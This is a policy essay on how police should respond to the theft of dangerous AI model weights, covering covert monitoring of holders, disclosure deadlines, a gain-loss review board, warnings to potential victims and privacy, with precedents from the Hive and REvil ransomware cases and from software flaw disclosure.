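The FBI helped victims of Hive, a group that encrypted files and demanded payment to unlock them, while it kept watching the group. It got into Hive's network in July 2022 and over about six months gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims under attack. It then seized the group's servers in January 2023. The Justice Department estimated that the keys had saved victims $130 million in ransom. Hive may not have found the unpaid ransoms suspicious, since some victims always refuse to pay or recover their files from backups.

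A stolen model has no equivalent of a decryption key, so to stop an attack, the police may have to cut off the holder's server or warn the target. They can sometimes disguise the reason, for example by having a cloud company suspend the account over a genuine billing problem. This won't work often, because holders will notice if every planned attack fails.

The policy also requires the police to know what a holder is planning. If they can't see how someone uses the model, they should treat that person as barely under observation and consider an arrest, even without evidence of a plot.

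### Deadlines and triggers

Investigators should choose an end date before they start watching, because they will nearly always have a reason to continue. One more payment might identify another buyer, and the harm from waiting usually falls on other people. Wasil and colleagues recommend that the government decide in advance what would activate an emergency plan. The plan would list contacts at AI companies and computing providers, and officials would practise it in regular drills. Wasil and colleagues also warn that the government may have only days or weeks to respond, which leaves little time to find out who can shut down a server overseas outside working hours.

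A plan for stolen weights might use these triggers:

| What happens | What the police do |
|---|---|
| Evidence suggests that a holder is preparing an attack | Stop that holder and warn the target, even if this exposes the watch |
| A seller threatens to publish the weights on a certain date | Act against all identified holders before that date |
| Two weekly estimates in a row show more unidentified holders | End the watch |
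| Officers lose sight of a dangerous holder's activity | Search or arrest if they know where the holder is |
| Holders begin deleting accounts or discussing the police | Act the same day |
| An open-weight model with the same dangerous ability appears | Drop the emergency timetable and build the criminal cases at normal speed |

Software security has a precedent for fixed deadlines. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, tells the software's maker about each flaw and publishes it after a set period. That period is currently 90 days, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reports that it will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Anthropic is also cutting its period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others.

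Both organisations gave much the same reason. Secrecy protects users only while nobody else knows about the flaw, and AI has made it more likely that somebody else will find it. Police who keep a theft secret also rely on an advantage that may not last. They already know that at least one other person has the weights, so their deadline should probably be shorter than 30 days unless the copies are spreading very slowly.

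Fixed deadlines have critics, including the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, whom ITPro quotes as warning that Project Zero's new policy could make overworked software maintainers "burn out and give up". A deadline could similarly force police into raids they haven't prepared for. They should be able to request extensions of a few days at a time, but they should have to say whom they expect to identify in that time and how. Someone outside the investigation should decide whether to grant each extension.

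### Who should decide

US military planners have a procedure for this kind of choice, called an intelligence gain–loss review. Before an operation against an enemy's network, they compare the operation's expected benefit with the intelligence they might lose. They ask what a source is providing, whether the operation would reveal that source, and whether they could achieve the same result another way. According to C4ISRNET, the headquarters that defends the US military's networks operates only inside them, so it passes important information to Cyber Command, which may act elsewhere. It does so partly to allow for this kind of review.

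The review makes people state what they expect to lose by acting. Its weakness is that future intelligence is hard to value, and the agency that runs the source knows the most about it and has the most reason to overvalue it. For a stolen model, the reviewers could ask how many new holders the source had revealed in the past week. If it had revealed none for two weeks, they would need a good reason to expect more.

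The US government uses a different procedure when it discovers a secret flaw in software. An intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw for spying, but the public would be safer if the software's maker fixed it. The *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, an agency submits the flaw and an interagency board makes the final decision. The White House stressed that the board includes departments with protective missions and others with broader interests, such as State and Commerce.

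A board for stolen weights could borrow the presumption in favour of disclosure. The police would have to justify each further week of watching, and if the board couldn't agree, the police would act. The government could publish the board's rules and membership, as it did for software flaws, before any theft happened, and keep the board's decisions on active cases secret.

The process for software flaws has also drawn criticism that applies here, because a secret kept for its intelligence value can harm people who had no say in keeping it. Inside Privacy writes that the government published its rules after allegations that major cyberattacks had used flaws it had kept secret. The best-known example is WannaCry, which spread through hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. It used a flaw that the National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly known about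 for years. Microsoft had released a repair in March, but many users hadn't installed it.

The NSA uses such flaws and also provides the secretariat that manages the process. A board for stolen weights should avoid this arrangement, because the agency watching the holders shouldn't control what the other members see. Government agencies hold every seat on the existing board, so no member represents only the likely victims. An independent member could do so, given a security clearance and the right to take an objection to the head of government.

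The process is also too slow for stolen weights. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that it needs to change because AI is about to uncover many new flaws. The existing rules give agencies five working days to respond to a proposal and require withheld flaws to be reviewed again only once a year. When the number of holders can double in less than three weeks, a board would need to meet within a day of the theft and at least weekly after that.

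The group would also need to be small. A police commander, a prosecutor, an intelligence officer, a cyber-defence official and the independent member might be enough, with a biologist or another specialist when the model's abilities require one. The chair should come from outside the agency running the watch. The commander should be able to stop an imminent attack without waiting for a meeting, but not to extend the watch alone. If the holders are in several countries, each country's police will want to be part of the decision, and the members should agree beforehand that any of them can act to save lives.

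### Warning the people at risk

The legal duty to warn potential victims is narrow. A 2015 directive requires US intelligence agencies to warn people of any nationality about impending threats of intentional killing, serious injury or kidnapping. Officials can waive this requirement in some cases, including when a warning would unduly endanger intelligence sources. The directive would cover a plan to poison a town's water but not a plan to steal a company's data. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998) that if police know, or should know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life, they must take reasonable steps to prevent it.

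Neither rule clearly requires the authorities to tell the public that somebody has stolen a dangerous model. They may not yet know of any particular victim or planned attack. Whether to give a general warning is therefore mostly a policy question, and the board should decide it separately from the arrests.

The FBI faced this choice in July 2021, after the criminal group REvil attacked customers of the software company Kaseya and locked the files of up to 1,500 businesses. The Washington Post later reported that the FBI had secretly obtained a key to unlock the files but held it back for almost three weeks, partly because it was planning an operation against REvil and didn't want to alert the group. REvil's websites went offline before the FBI could act, so the operation never happened.

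The FBI's delay in releasing the key could have been justified, since a successful operation might have spared later victims. But the delay was certain to harm existing victims, and the operation might not have succeeded. Police who want to withhold a warning about stolen weights should have to estimate how likely their operation is to succeed, and release the warning if that chance falls.

The developer of a stolen model can give potential victims some help without revealing the theft. In 2026 the US government set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Department of War run it, and it checks reports, removes duplicates and helps coordinate repairs. The developer could submit the flaws that its own copy of the model finds, which would be unlikely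 to attract attention among thousands of other reports.

The large number of other flaw reports would hide these ones, but it could also delay the repairs. VulnCheck, a security company, counted 100,000 newly discovered flaws in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to ITPro. The clearinghouse would have to prioritize the stolen model's flaws, so at least a few of its staff would need to know why.

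### Privacy and the developer's wish for secrecy

The longer investigators watch, the more information they also collect about people who have done nothing wrong. Police who record a torrent's users will gather the addresses of households that share a connection with a downloader. If they take over a service that runs a stolen model, they may read medical or financial questions from customers who thought it was a legitimate discount service.

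Courts provide some protection. A US wiretap order, for example, lasts at most 30 days unless a judge extends it, and investigators must limit their collection of irrelevant conversations. But a judge who extends the order is mainly deciding whether the surveillance is lawful, and may never consider whether another month of it would let more people obtain the weights. The board should review that question and also require the police to delete information about anyone they have ruled out.

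The developer may have its own reasons to keep watching quietly. News of a theft could frighten customers and investors, especially if the company is preparing to sell shares. *Supporting Security of Large AI Models Against Theft*, a student memo from an April 2023 cyber operations class, argues that market pressures can discourage companies from disclosing security incidents. It adds that a thief might use the model in countries where the developer has few customers, so the theft might hardly affect the developer's profits. The memo is a modest source, and its author warned that it was rushed, but the reasoning is sound. Most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who have no connection with the developer.

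A developer could also push for action too early. It might want a public takedown to protect its trade secrets, even if that would warn holders the police were about to identify. The police need the developer's help in either case, because it knows what the model can do and can test suspected copies. The developer should therefore give the board evidence but have no vote on when to act.

For a company listed in the United States, the board's deadline should also fall within the 30 days that the Attorney General can initially delay the notice to investors. A watch of two or three weeks would fit. If the police wanted longer, they would have to justify the extra time to the board and the Attorney General.
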